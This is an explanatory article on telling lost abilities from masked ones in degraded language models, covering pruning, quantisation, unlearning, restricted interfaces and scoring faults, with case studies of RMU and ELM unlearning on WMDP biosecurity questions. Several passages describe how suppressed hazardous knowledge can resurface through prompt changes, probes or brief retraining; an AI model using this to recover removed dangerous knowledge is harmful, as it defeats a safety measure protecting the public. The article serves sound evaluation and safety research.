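# Whether a degraded model's low score shows a lost ability or a failure to express it

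## How models are degraded and how their answers are scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. After training a model, developers often compress it to run on cheaper hardware, train it further to remove unwanted knowledge, or place it behind an interface that limits what it can read and write. Its test scores often fall afterwards. A degraded model is one whose outputs have worsened because of such a change. The intact model is the same model before the change, tested in the same way. A low score from a degraded model can mean that an ability is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer shows it in the test.

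Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, asked a model when the Azores were discovered, and it correctly answered "Around 1427". They then pruned the model, deleting some of its internal numbers to make it cheaper to run. The pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is vague but true, and the marking program counted it as wrong. When the same pruned model was given a list of possible answers, it picked the right one.

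Pruning may have destroyed something the model needs to arrive at 1427, or the model may still be able to arrive at it, but another answer is now more likely when the model has to write its own. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (Hoang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) calls the knowledge "forgotten" in the first case and "displaced" in the second. Forgotten knowledge has to be restored from outside, through retraining, while displaced knowledge needs only a better prompt. In the second case the model keeps its capacity, meaning what it can do under stated favourable conditions, but loses access to it.

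Someone deploying a compressed model needs to know whether it has lost an ability or is failing to express it, because the repairs differ. Adding an example to the prompt takes very little work, retraining takes much more, and milder compression saves less. The usual summary figures are a poor guide to the damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compressed four models and tuned the compression to raise perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts running text, as little as possible. Perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory fell by 10–23%. Most of the lost facts were rare.

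Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and argued that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They added that a model without the knowledge stays safe even if a user gets past its refusals. This protection depends on the knowledge being gone. If the model still has it but fails to express it, a determined user may recover it with the right prompt or a short course of retraining. Besides the low scores, Li and colleagues reported that adversarial attacks, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal values, failed to recover what their method had removed.

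### How a model produces an answer

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and keeps unchanged from one question to the next. Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized model, has about eight billion weights and needs more than 16 gigabytes to store them at 16 bits each (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *AMS-QUANT*). Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, where it multiplies them by the weights. The intermediate results are called activations, and the model computes them anew for every input.

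At the end of the stack, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Qwen3-8B, the main model in Wen and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even if its probability is 0.30 and the runner-up's is 0.29. In the Azores case, the first token of the right answer still ranked third after pruning, so greedy decoding did not choose it. Each later token depends on those already written, so a small change in probabilities at the first position can change the whole answer.

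### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Sparsity is the proportion of zeros among the weights in the pruned layers. Unstructured pruning can put the zeros anywhere, while structured pruning removes whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. Other patterns fall between the two, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which some chips can use to run faster.

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. It overlooks the fact that a small weight may multiply a very large input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed WANDA to correct for this. WANDA scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input:

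score = |weight| × input norm

The norm is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over a sample of text. Suppose two weights feed the same output. One is 0.1 and its input has norm 8, so it scores 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. The other is 0.5 and its input has norm 1, so it scores 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the weight of 0.1, but WANDA deletes the weight of 0.5 because removing it changes the output less. WANDA compares only weights that feed the same output, removes the lowest-scoring share of them and leaves the rest unchanged. Inputs in large language models often differ greatly in size, and a few features can be about 100 times larger than the typical value.

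The input norms come from a calibration sample, for which Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text. A weight that matters only for material missing from the sample tends to get a low score, so a pruned model may do well on some subjects or languages and badly on others.

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) also changes the weights that remain. It works through the model layer by layer. When it removes a weight, it adjusts others in the same row to keep the layer's output on the calibration text as close as possible to the original. On a model with 175 billion weights, it removed 60% of the weights with minor loss of accuracy, whereas magnitude pruning maintained accuracy only up to 10% and caused it to collapse beyond 30%.

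The damage depends heavily on the method and the size of the model. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity, its mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with WANDA and 54.9% with SparseGPT. WANDA lowered LLaMA-65B's mean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest value on a coarse grid. In the common version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Astro*, describe, the largest absolute value in a group of weights fixes the spacing of the grid:

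step = largest absolute value / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 7. Take the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.04. The step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, and the three weights become 0.70, −0.30 and 0. (Definitions vary a little: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, divide by 8.)

One unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for every other weight that shares it. If the first weight were 2.80, the step would be 0.40, and −0.31 would become −0.40. Quantisation methods therefore usually divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step. The rounding is irreversible because different weights, such as 0.04 and −0.02, both become 0, and the stored model contains nothing to distinguish them.

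Weight-only quantisation rounds the weights once, before the model is used, and leaves the activations at 16 bits. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) calls it a standard deployment technique at 3 or 4 bits per weight. It saves memory and time spent moving weights, but the chip still does arithmetic at the higher precision. The effect on scores can be small until the weights are rounded to very few bits. When Lv and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to a 6-bit floating-point format, its accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 84.2%. It fell to 76.8% in a 4-bit format.

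Activation quantisation rounds the intermediate values while the model is running. It follows the same rule but computes a new step for each token from the largest activation at that position, so the error changes with the input. One very large activation makes the step large, and every value smaller than half a step becomes zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that this deletion harms a model's ability to retrieve items from its prompt far more than random noise of the same size. A report that a model "runs at 4 bits" does not specify which numbers the developer rounded.

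### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It uses a forget set, which holds text the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep. To test unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Since the authors do not exist, the models cannot have learned about them anywhere else. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the retain set covers the others.

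Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. A common form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses the direction on the forget set and adjusts the weights so that the right answers become less probable. Used alone, it wrecks the model: Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which it destroyed nearly all of the model's general usefulness. Developers therefore combine two terms and minimise the total:

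total = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalises right answers on the forget set, the retain loss penalises mistakes on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. With such a constraint, usefulness on the same benchmark fell by 18%. Li and colleagues instead used a method that moves the model's activations away from their original values on hazardous text and keeps them near those values on harmless text.

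Unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, but the training objective is weaker. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, gives a typical definition, which requires the model's output to a forget-set prompt to differ substantially from the unwanted response. A model can satisfy that by losing the information or by learning to write something else. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that gradient-based methods may suppress knowledge without deleting it. An unlearned model may also lose things that nobody meant to remove, because the retain set can contain only a sample of everything the model should keep.

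### Restricted interfaces

A restricted interface limits what a model receives or may output, without changing its weights or numerical precision. It may restrict the answer format, as in a test that accepts only a single letter and so leaves no room for written working. It may also limit the number of output tokens. A limit of 32 is ample for a date but can cut off a long calculation before the result appears. Some interfaces withhold tools, so a model that normally runs code for arithmetic has to multiply large numbers in text. Others shorten the context, which may remove the paragraph that contained the answer.

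Restrictions such as a token limit change nothing stored in the model, so a lower score under them cannot come from erased knowledge. They also combine with the other kinds of degradation. For example, a quantised model that writes longer solutions than the intact model will reach the same token limit more often.

### From question to score

There are several steps between a question and its score, and a fault at any of them lowers the score. The table follows the procedure Wen and colleagues used for open answers, in which the pruned model failed on the Azores.

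| Step | What happens | A fault that lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model receives a passage, the question and an instruction to answer in a few words | A length limit cuts off the part of the passage with the answer |
| Computation | The weights turn the prompt into next-token probabilities | Pruning or rounding shifts the probabilities |
| Decoding | Greedy decoding writes at most 32 tokens | The right token ranks third, or the text stops too early |
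| Answer extraction | A script strips out any reasoning the model wrote before its answer | The script keeps the wrong part of the text |
| Marking | A script ignores capitals and punctuation and looks for a match with the reference answer | The model gives an acceptable answer in other words |

The Azores question came with a passage to read, so it tested whether the model could find and report a date. A failure there is not evidence that pruning erased the date from the model's weights. The answer "the 15th century" is roughly right, since 1427 falls in that century, but a program that compares strings gives it no credit because it does not contain "1427". Some of the drop in a degraded model's score may come from answers like this one.

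In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives to each listed option and counts the most probable one as its answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in unlearned models, describes this procedure for the WMDP questions. The model writes nothing, so a short token budget or a faulty extraction script cannot lower its score. With four options, the right answer only has to be more probable than three others, while under greedy decoding its first token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. The pruned model could therefore fail a test that requires a written answer and pass a multiple-choice test with the same underlying probabilities.

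### Chance level

Chance level is the score a model would get by guessing, with no relevant knowledge. For questions with four options and one right answer, it is 25%, or about 1,039 of the 4,157 WMDP questions. For open questions, chance level is usually close to zero, because a random string of words almost never matches the reference answer.

Multiple-choice scores are easy to misread unless they are corrected for guessing. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. The share it answers without guessing is then (score − 0.25) / 0.75. This share is 60% for an intact model that scores 70%, and 20% for a degraded model that scores 40%. The raw score has fallen by less than half, but the share answered without guessing has fallen by two thirds. Real models can often rule out one or two options without being able to identify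 the answer, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

Scores on small tests also vary around the chance level. On 100 four-option questions, guessing usually gives a score between 17% and 33%, so a score of 30% is weak evidence of any knowledge. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for a score far below 25% on a long test, because a model with no information should not avoid the right option so consistently. The model may be avoiding answers it can still identify, or the marking may be faulty. A score of 25% means that the model did no better than guessing under that test's conditions, which can happen whether its knowledge was erased or is only inaccessible.

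## What it means to keep an ability without showing it

The claim that a degraded model still has an ability it does not show is about what the model would do in other conditions, so one bad score cannot refute it. Linguists and philosophers have long studied such claims about people, and their work helps settle what would count as evidence for or against them.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Fluent speakers lose the thread of long sentences, get distracted and make slips. Competence is only one of the factors that shape what they say, so a slip is weak evidence that a speaker does not know the rule.

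In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. The same test can lower one's score more than the other's for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, extend the point to comparisons between models and conclude that a fair comparison may need different conditions for each model. For example, an intact model and its quantised copy may need different token limits if the copy writes longer solutions.

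Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models. In a preprint of the paper, they avoid the word "knows" because whether a model knows anything is controversial. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions". A student who cheats passes without competence, while a student who panics fails despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for success without competence. They call the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing competence "auxiliary oversight".

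The word "ideal" doesn't specify how much help a system may get, and with enough help almost any system can meet almost any standard. An evaluator can test the claim only after replacing "ideal" with a list of conditions.

### How a capable model can fail

An auxiliary factor lowers a model's performance without being part of the competence under test. Millière and Rathkopf describe three that affect language models: task demands, computational bottlenecks and interference between mechanisms.

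Task demands are what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from research on grammar, in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the bare task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. Hu and Frank found a similar effect when they compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences instead of asking it which was better English.

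It is not always obvious what counts as an extra demand. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat the average person at continuing patterns of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code.

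Millière and Rathkopf propose deciding such cases by looking at which parts of the system explain its success. A failure counts against the competence only if it comes from those parts, and is otherwise auxiliary. By this test, a pruned model's ability to retrieve a date would be damaged if pruning removed weights that the intact model uses to retrieve it. If pruning affected only the weights that turn the date into a short written answer, the model would have failed a task demand. In practice, evaluators rarely know which weights do which job, and the same weights may do both.

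A computational bottleneck limits how much calculation a model can do before it answers. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more passes through its layers, so it may solve a problem that it gets wrong when it has to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal calculation many times without writing anything. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It gave "jars" the higher probability after a few repetitions, but preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and the sentence stayed the same, so only the amount of calculation can explain the change.

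In interference, a model has a mechanism that solves the problem, but another mechanism disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network developed a general method but still did badly on new sums, because the answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method. Its scores on new sums improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Unlearning could deliberately produce the same situation by training a model to write something else while the mechanism behind the right answer stays in place.

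### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea in philosophy that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. They include trying because success alone doesn't show ability. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model writes 57, which is correct, but this isn't evidence that it can add.

They therefore propose what they call a conditional analysis of model abilities. A model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a certain prompt and decoding rule, under which the following holds reliably across a range of questions:

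if the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the output is a success

The first half of this conditional stands in for trying. Harding and Sharadin use "try" as a convenient label and do not assume that models have intentions. To find out whether a model is trying, they suggest changing the question in two ways:

- Make a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24. The output should change.
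- Make a change that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The output should stay the same.

The model told to write 57 fails the first check because it also writes 57 for 24 + 34. A model told to write a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second check.

A model can attempt a task and fail. Suppose a degraded model answers 56 to every wording of 23 + 34, and 57 to every wording of 24 + 34. It is trying to add and getting it wrong, which counts against its ability to add under those conditions. If it answers both questions with the same irrelevant sentence, it is not trying to add, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it can. This distinction also helps explain why prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in a prompt get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step working makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

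Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards every output that is not an attempt and calculates the success rate on the rest. This is risky with a damaged model, because quantisation may make it give different answers to different wordings of a question. Those answers would not count as attempts, so the procedure would discard failures that the damage caused. Suppose a model gives stable answers to 40 of 200 questions, and 36 of them are right. It succeeds in 90% of its attempts but on only 18% of the questions. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. An evaluator should report both percentages.

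"Reliably" also has to be defined with a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a question within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold ε, success is practically impossible. Above a higher threshold δ, the model solves the question reliably, and in between, it succeeds only sometimes. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so one right answer among many is poor evidence of a reliable ability. For dangerous abilities, however, an evaluator may want a low threshold, because a single success could do harm.

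A model that never tries is a problem for this analysis. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model whose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt any. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They mention a possible amendment requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and suggest measuring availability by the probability the model gives to that action. With this amendment, a model that has perfectly unlearned an ability lacks it, even if the information remains in its weights. That verdict is reasonable for someone worried about clever prompts, but less reassuring for someone worried about users who can retrain the model.

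### Masks, finks and general ability

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A good baseball player has the general ability to hit a home run even while asleep, but whether the player has the specific ability to hit one off the next pitch depends on the circumstances. Harding and Sharadin make the same distinction for models. A model that can do long division but runs under a 32-token limit keeps its general ability but lacks the specific ability to do long division under that limit.

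When a degraded model keeps a general ability without showing it, the ability is masked, which means that something stops the model from showing the ability without taking it away. Similarly, a glass in thick packing doesn't break when dropped, but it is still fragile and would break without the packing. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model can still produce harmful output even though the system as a whole cannot.

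The comparison with glass works well for restricted interfaces, which leave the model unchanged. It works less well for pruning and unlearning, which change the weights, as if the glass itself had been altered. The altered model may still have the ability, but the evaluator has to show this and cannot assume it from how the original model performed.

A fink changes an object at the moment it is tested. The philosopher C. B. Martin introduced the idea in 1994 with a device attached to a dead electric wire. The device makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so current would flow on contact even though the wire is not live beforehand. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the first touch.

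Retraining a degraded model to see whether an ability returns may create the ability that the evaluator then finds. A test can also trigger a change that hides an ability. For example, if a service switches to a more heavily compressed copy of the model whenever a prompt is long, a test with long prompts never reaches the copy that could have passed.

Masks and finks concern whether an ability can be shown, but a model may also contain information without having any ability to use it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk could not use that information to find their way. Someone who always held the map the wrong way round would use it but reliably get lost. A degraded model could likewise hold the right date in its activations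 while no later layer can use it. If no permitted change of conditions gets the model to use the date, the model still has the information but has lost the capacity to answer.

### Whether the distinction excuses every failure

A model's defender can always blame a low score on the prompt, then the token limit, then the decoding rule, and so on. Clinicians face a similar difficulty when they have to tell a lost memory from an inaccessible one. But blaming any such factor is a causal claim, which can turn out to be false. If the token limit caused the failure, raising it should raise the score. If the score stays at 40% with ten times as many tokens, the limit was not the main problem.

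The defender can then point to another factor, and no finite set of tests covers them all. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, finding one suitable set of conditions in which a model reliably succeeds when it tries is enough to show that it has the ability. Failure under ten sets of conditions supports a verdict of loss only for those ten. Evaluators can limit such objections by listing the conditions before the test and accepting the verdict for that list, but they cannot prove that no other conditions would have worked.

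#### How much help is too much

A more serious problem is that almost any large network could learn almost any task with enough training. If training counts as help, almost every large model has almost every ability, and the fact that a degraded model "could do it with help" does not distinguish a kept ability from a lost one.

Harding and Sharadin reply that retraining produces a different model, so the retrained model's success is at most indirect evidence of what the earlier one could do. If a model learns to do something after very little retraining, compared with its original training, it probably already had most of what it needed. They suggest that the amount of computing required could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. This makes the question one of degree rather than yes or no, and the evaluator still has to choose a cutoff.

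Prompts need limits as well, because a prompt can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases with their test for trying. Suppose the prompt states that the Azores were discovered in 1427, and the model gives that date. If the model answers 1527 when the date in the prompt is changed to 1527, it is copying. This is a problem when testing recall from memory, because the passage gives the answer away. In a test of reading comprehension, such as Wen and colleagues' experiment, the passage is part of the question and the model should follow it.

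One can also think of the limit in terms of information. Picking one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so a model with no knowledge would need 200 bits from elsewhere to get 100 such questions right. An instruction to "answer with a year", written without access to the answers and used for every question, supplies none of the bits that distinguish one year from another. Information about the answers can still leak in if the evaluator tries many prompts and keeps the best. If 1,000 prompts each produce new random guesses on 100 four-option questions, the best prompt will typically score about 39%. To avoid this, evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another.

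Some kinds of help are harder to classify. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of a model with 14 billion weights when it reasoned step by step and when it did not. They averaged or otherwise summarised the differences over many prompts, converted the result to fit the activations of a related model half the size, and added it to them while the smaller model worked. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without retraining.

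The help came from a larger model, but it didn't supply the answers, since the researchers used unlabelled prompts and added the same direction for every problem. They also found larger gains where the ability was already better represented in the receiving model, which supports their view that the method strengthens abilities the model already has. An evaluator who allows no help from other models would still have to exclude this method.

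Help that raises a degraded model's score may simply have supplied the answers. The best way to check is to give the same help to a never-trained reference, a comparable model that never saw the material. If the reference's score rises as much as the degraded model's, the help supplied the answers. If only the degraded model improves, the gain must depend partly on something already in that model.

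#### Whether only behaviour matters

Some engineers would drop the distinction and describe only what a system does under stated conditions. Balasubramanian and colleagues come close to this and use "capability" and "behavior" interchangeably. They define a capability as a measurable behaviour, and count it as present in a model if:

average score over a set of questions and prompts ≥ threshold

The score must also stay above the threshold when the wording changes slightly. The definition suits a product that people will use in one fixed way. If a customer-service model runs under a 32-token limit that nobody can change, its score under that limit reflects what customers get, and a hidden ability to give longer answers doesn't help them. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) gives another reason to distrust ideas from human psychology, arguing that assumptions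 carried over from humans may constrain how researchers build and evaluate models.

For a degraded model, though, which repair to choose and whether unlearning is safe both depend on how the model behaves when the conditions change, so the score under the original conditions is not enough to decide either. Balasubramanian and colleagues themselves separate latent capabilities, which prompting or added activations can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Their definition also depends on which prompts are in the set, so the evaluator still has to specify what help is allowed.

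### What has the ability

The name "Llama-3.1-8B" may refer to the developer's released weights, a copy of them rounded to 4 bits, or a service that runs that copy with a search tool. One of these can have an ability that another lacks.

Harding and Sharadin take a model to be its architecture and weights, and treat the decoding rule, the prompt and any filters as background conditions. They accept that this division is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that anything fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model, while anything evaluators vary belongs to the background conditions.

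The choice of background conditions matters a great deal for quantisation. If an evaluator treats the number of bits as a background condition, the favourable conditions include 16 bits, where the model works as it always did. Quantisation can then never destroy an ability, whatever it does to the scores. That doesn't help someone who has only the 4-bit file and cannot recover the original weights from it. To find out what quantisation destroyed, the evaluator has to assess what the rounded weights can do. Likewise, restoring the weights that pruning deleted does not count as help.

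If a model's activations are rounded but its stored weights are unchanged, the weights keep the ability, and whoever runs the model can switch the rounding off to get the old behaviour back. On a chip that can only run the model with rounded activations, that ability is lost. An evaluator can report both findings without contradiction, as long as the report attributes the kept ability to the weights and the loss to the weights running on that chip.

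Tools can hide damage to a model's weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its work. If pruning removes a fact from the weights, a harness with a search tool may still find it, so the system can answer a question that the weights alone cannot. A harness can also hide an ability that the model still has, for instance by filtering the output, but anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter.

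### The claim to write down before testing

Before testing, an evaluator should write down which system the claim is about, which ability, what help is allowed and what the comparison is. Imagine a firm that trains a model on its catalogue of 300 products and then rounds the weights to 4 bits. The firm asks for each product's warranty period in months. The model gave the right answer for 90% of the products before rounding and gives it for 55% afterwards. "The model still knows the catalogue" is too vague to test. The firm could write this instead:

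> We will test whether the 4-bit weights can state a product's warranty period from memory, given up to 200 tokens and one fixed prompt with five solved examples. We will choose the prompt using 50 products and test on the other 250. We will not provide the catalogue or a search tool, retrain the model or return to 16 bits. We will count the ability as surviving if, with the same help for all models, the 4-bit weights score within 10 percentage points of the 16-bit weights and a never-trained reference scores below 30%.

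The never-trained reference is the same model from before its training on the catalogue, also rounded to 4 bits. The firm also gives the 16-bit weights the new prompt, because a better prompt might help any model, and using it only on the degraded model could favour that model in the comparison. The table gives some results the firm might see.

| 4-bit weights | 16-bit weights | Never-trained reference | What the firm can conclude |
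|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 91% | 12% | The ability survived, and the original test did not bring it out |
| 57% | 91% | 12% | The help made almost no difference, which supports a loss under these conditions |
| 74% | 91% | 12% | The help recovered part of the loss, but the score misses the firm's margin |
| 88% | 91% | 80% | The help may have supplied most of the answers |

The last result could occur if most of the products have a 24-month warranty and the solved examples reveal this. A model could then score 80% by answering "24" every time. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying would detect this, because the firm would ask about products with unusual warranty periods and see whether the answer changes.

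If the firm connects the 4-bit model to a searchable copy of the catalogue and the score rises to 97%, it learns that the combined system can answer customers' questions, which may be all it needs. But the higher score gives no new evidence about whether the 4-bit weights still hold the warranty periods, because the written claim was about recall without a search tool.

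## Rule out faults in scoring and serving

The firm with the product catalogue could write down a careful claim and still reach the wrong verdict. If its marking script expects "24" and the 4-bit model now writes "two years", the score falls although the answer is right. A server that runs the model incorrectly can also lower the score while the stored weights stay undamaged. Checks for such faults come first because they need no retraining, and because a bad script or server would distort every later test as well:

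1. Read a random sample of the raw outputs, including some that the script marked as right.
2. Count the answers that the script could not parse separately from the wrong ones.
3. Count how often the model gives each answer, to see whether it gives the same one to everything.
4. Run the intact model through the same pipeline.
5. Run the degraded model on a second implementation, meaning the same weights on different software or hardware.

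### Separate missing answers from wrong ones

Marking scripts usually count an answer as wrong if it is unparseable, meaning that they cannot match it to any permitted answer. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, gave unlearned models multiple-choice questions and accepted an answer only if the next token was exactly "A", "B", "C" or "D". Refusals, explanations and gibberish all failed this check. If an explanation goes on to name the right option, marking it wrong is a scoring fault. A refusal may be a trained response, which is weak evidence about what the model could answer. Gibberish is a sign of damage, but the model may still have the knowledge.

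An evaluator can tell a scoring fault from a real model failure only by reading the outputs, and a modest sample is enough to rule out a large scoring fault. If none of 50 randomly chosen unparseable outputs contains the right answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all unparseable outputs do.

The evaluator should then report the parse rate, which is the share of questions with a parseable answer, next to the score. Strict accuracy counts unparseable answers as wrong, so:

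strict accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parseable answers

Accuracy among parseable answers can mislead as badly as strict accuracy. In *Large Models for Small Devices*, Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compressed models of about a billion weights and tested them on 100 yes/no questions from BoolQ. One version of Gemma 3 1B, with about 1% of the channels in part of each layer pruned, gave only one parseable answer. That answer happened to be right, so the model scored 100% among parseable answers, while its strict accuracy was 1%.

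### An unlearned model that stops answering in letters

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the biosecurity questions from WMDP. Zephyr-7B, the model in their main comparison, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly before unlearning. One of the methods, RMU, displaces a model's activations on hazardous text. Li and colleagues proposed it along with the WMDP questions.

The RMU model answered about 369 of every 1,000 questions with a letter and got 143 right. Its strict accuracy was 14.3%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because it gave no usable answer to the other 631 questions. It was right on 38.7% of the questions it did answer.

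The model's 38.7% accuracy on the 369 questions where it wrote a letter can't be extended to all the questions, because those 369 are not a random sample. Jang and colleagues checked this with multiple-choice scoring of the four letters, which needs no written answer. By this method, the model got 38.9% right where it had written a letter and 25.2%, almost exactly chance, where it had not. Its overall accuracy was 30.2%.

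Scoring by probabilities roughly doubled the RMU model's score, but guessing on the 631 unanswered questions would produce nearly all of that gain. After correction for guessing, the intact model answers about 55% of the questions correctly and the RMU model about 7%. The answer format explains why the RMU model scored below chance, but very little of the gap in knowledge between the two models.

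A second method, ELM, produced the opposite pattern. About 90% of the ELM model's answers were in the right format, but its accuracy was only about 30%. Some of the knowledge seems to have survived, even though those two figures make ELM look like the clearer case of lost knowledge. When Jang and colleagues changed the prompt in a way that gave away nothing about the answers, the ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, while the RMU model's barely moved. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's internal activations.

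| Measure | RMU | ELM | ELM, changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answers, strict accuracy | 14.3% | Just under 30% | 57.3% |
| Generated answers, parseable only | 38.7% | About 30% | 58.0% |
| Answer probabilities | 30.2% | About 30% | 57.1% |
| Probe | No meaningful information | Lower than with the changed prompt | High accuracy |

Jang and colleagues give two readings of the RMU result. They say the higher accuracy among parseable answers supports the idea that unlearning mainly suppresses output. They also conclude that unlearned models probably do not hide knowledge through the format of their answers. The probe result and the chance-level result on the unanswered questions both favour the second reading. Neither rules out that the knowledge would return quickly with retraining.

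The strict score was also unstable. Across 20 versions of the questions, the RMU model's parse rate ranged from 23% to 52% and its strict accuracy from 9% to 19%, while its accuracy measured from probabilities stayed between 27% and 33%. An evaluator who looked only at strict accuracy might have reported that a new prompt doubled the model's knowledge.

A faulty script probably doesn't explain the missing letters. On tinyMMLU, a set of 100 general questions, the same RMU model gave a letter 95% of the time and scored 59%. The script could therefore read its answers, and the missing letters were mostly confined to the subject that RMU had targeted. General questions can also reveal broader damage to a model. Four of the eight methods, including TAR, resisted every change of prompt but also lowered scores on tinyMMLU. Jang and colleagues suggest that part of this resistance may come from general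 damage to the models.

### A model that gives the same answer to everything

A model can produce perfectly parseable answers that no longer depend on the question. In the sample that Das and colleagues used, the right answer was "yes" to 70 questions and "no" to 30, so a program that always wrote "yes" would score 70%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by giving the two groups equal weight:

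balanced accuracy = (share of "yes" questions right + share of "no" questions right) / 2

The program that always writes "yes" gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. The table applies the formula to four of the models, all quantised to about 4 bits. The counts of right answers follow from the percentages that Das and colleagues report.

| Model | Right out of 70 "yes" | Right out of 30 "no" | Strict accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
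|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always writes "yes" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, unpruned | 60 | 15 | 75% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1% pruned, briefly retrained | 69 | 2 | 71% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, unpruned | 45 | 28 | 73% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 5% pruned | 1 | 30 | 31% | 50.7% |

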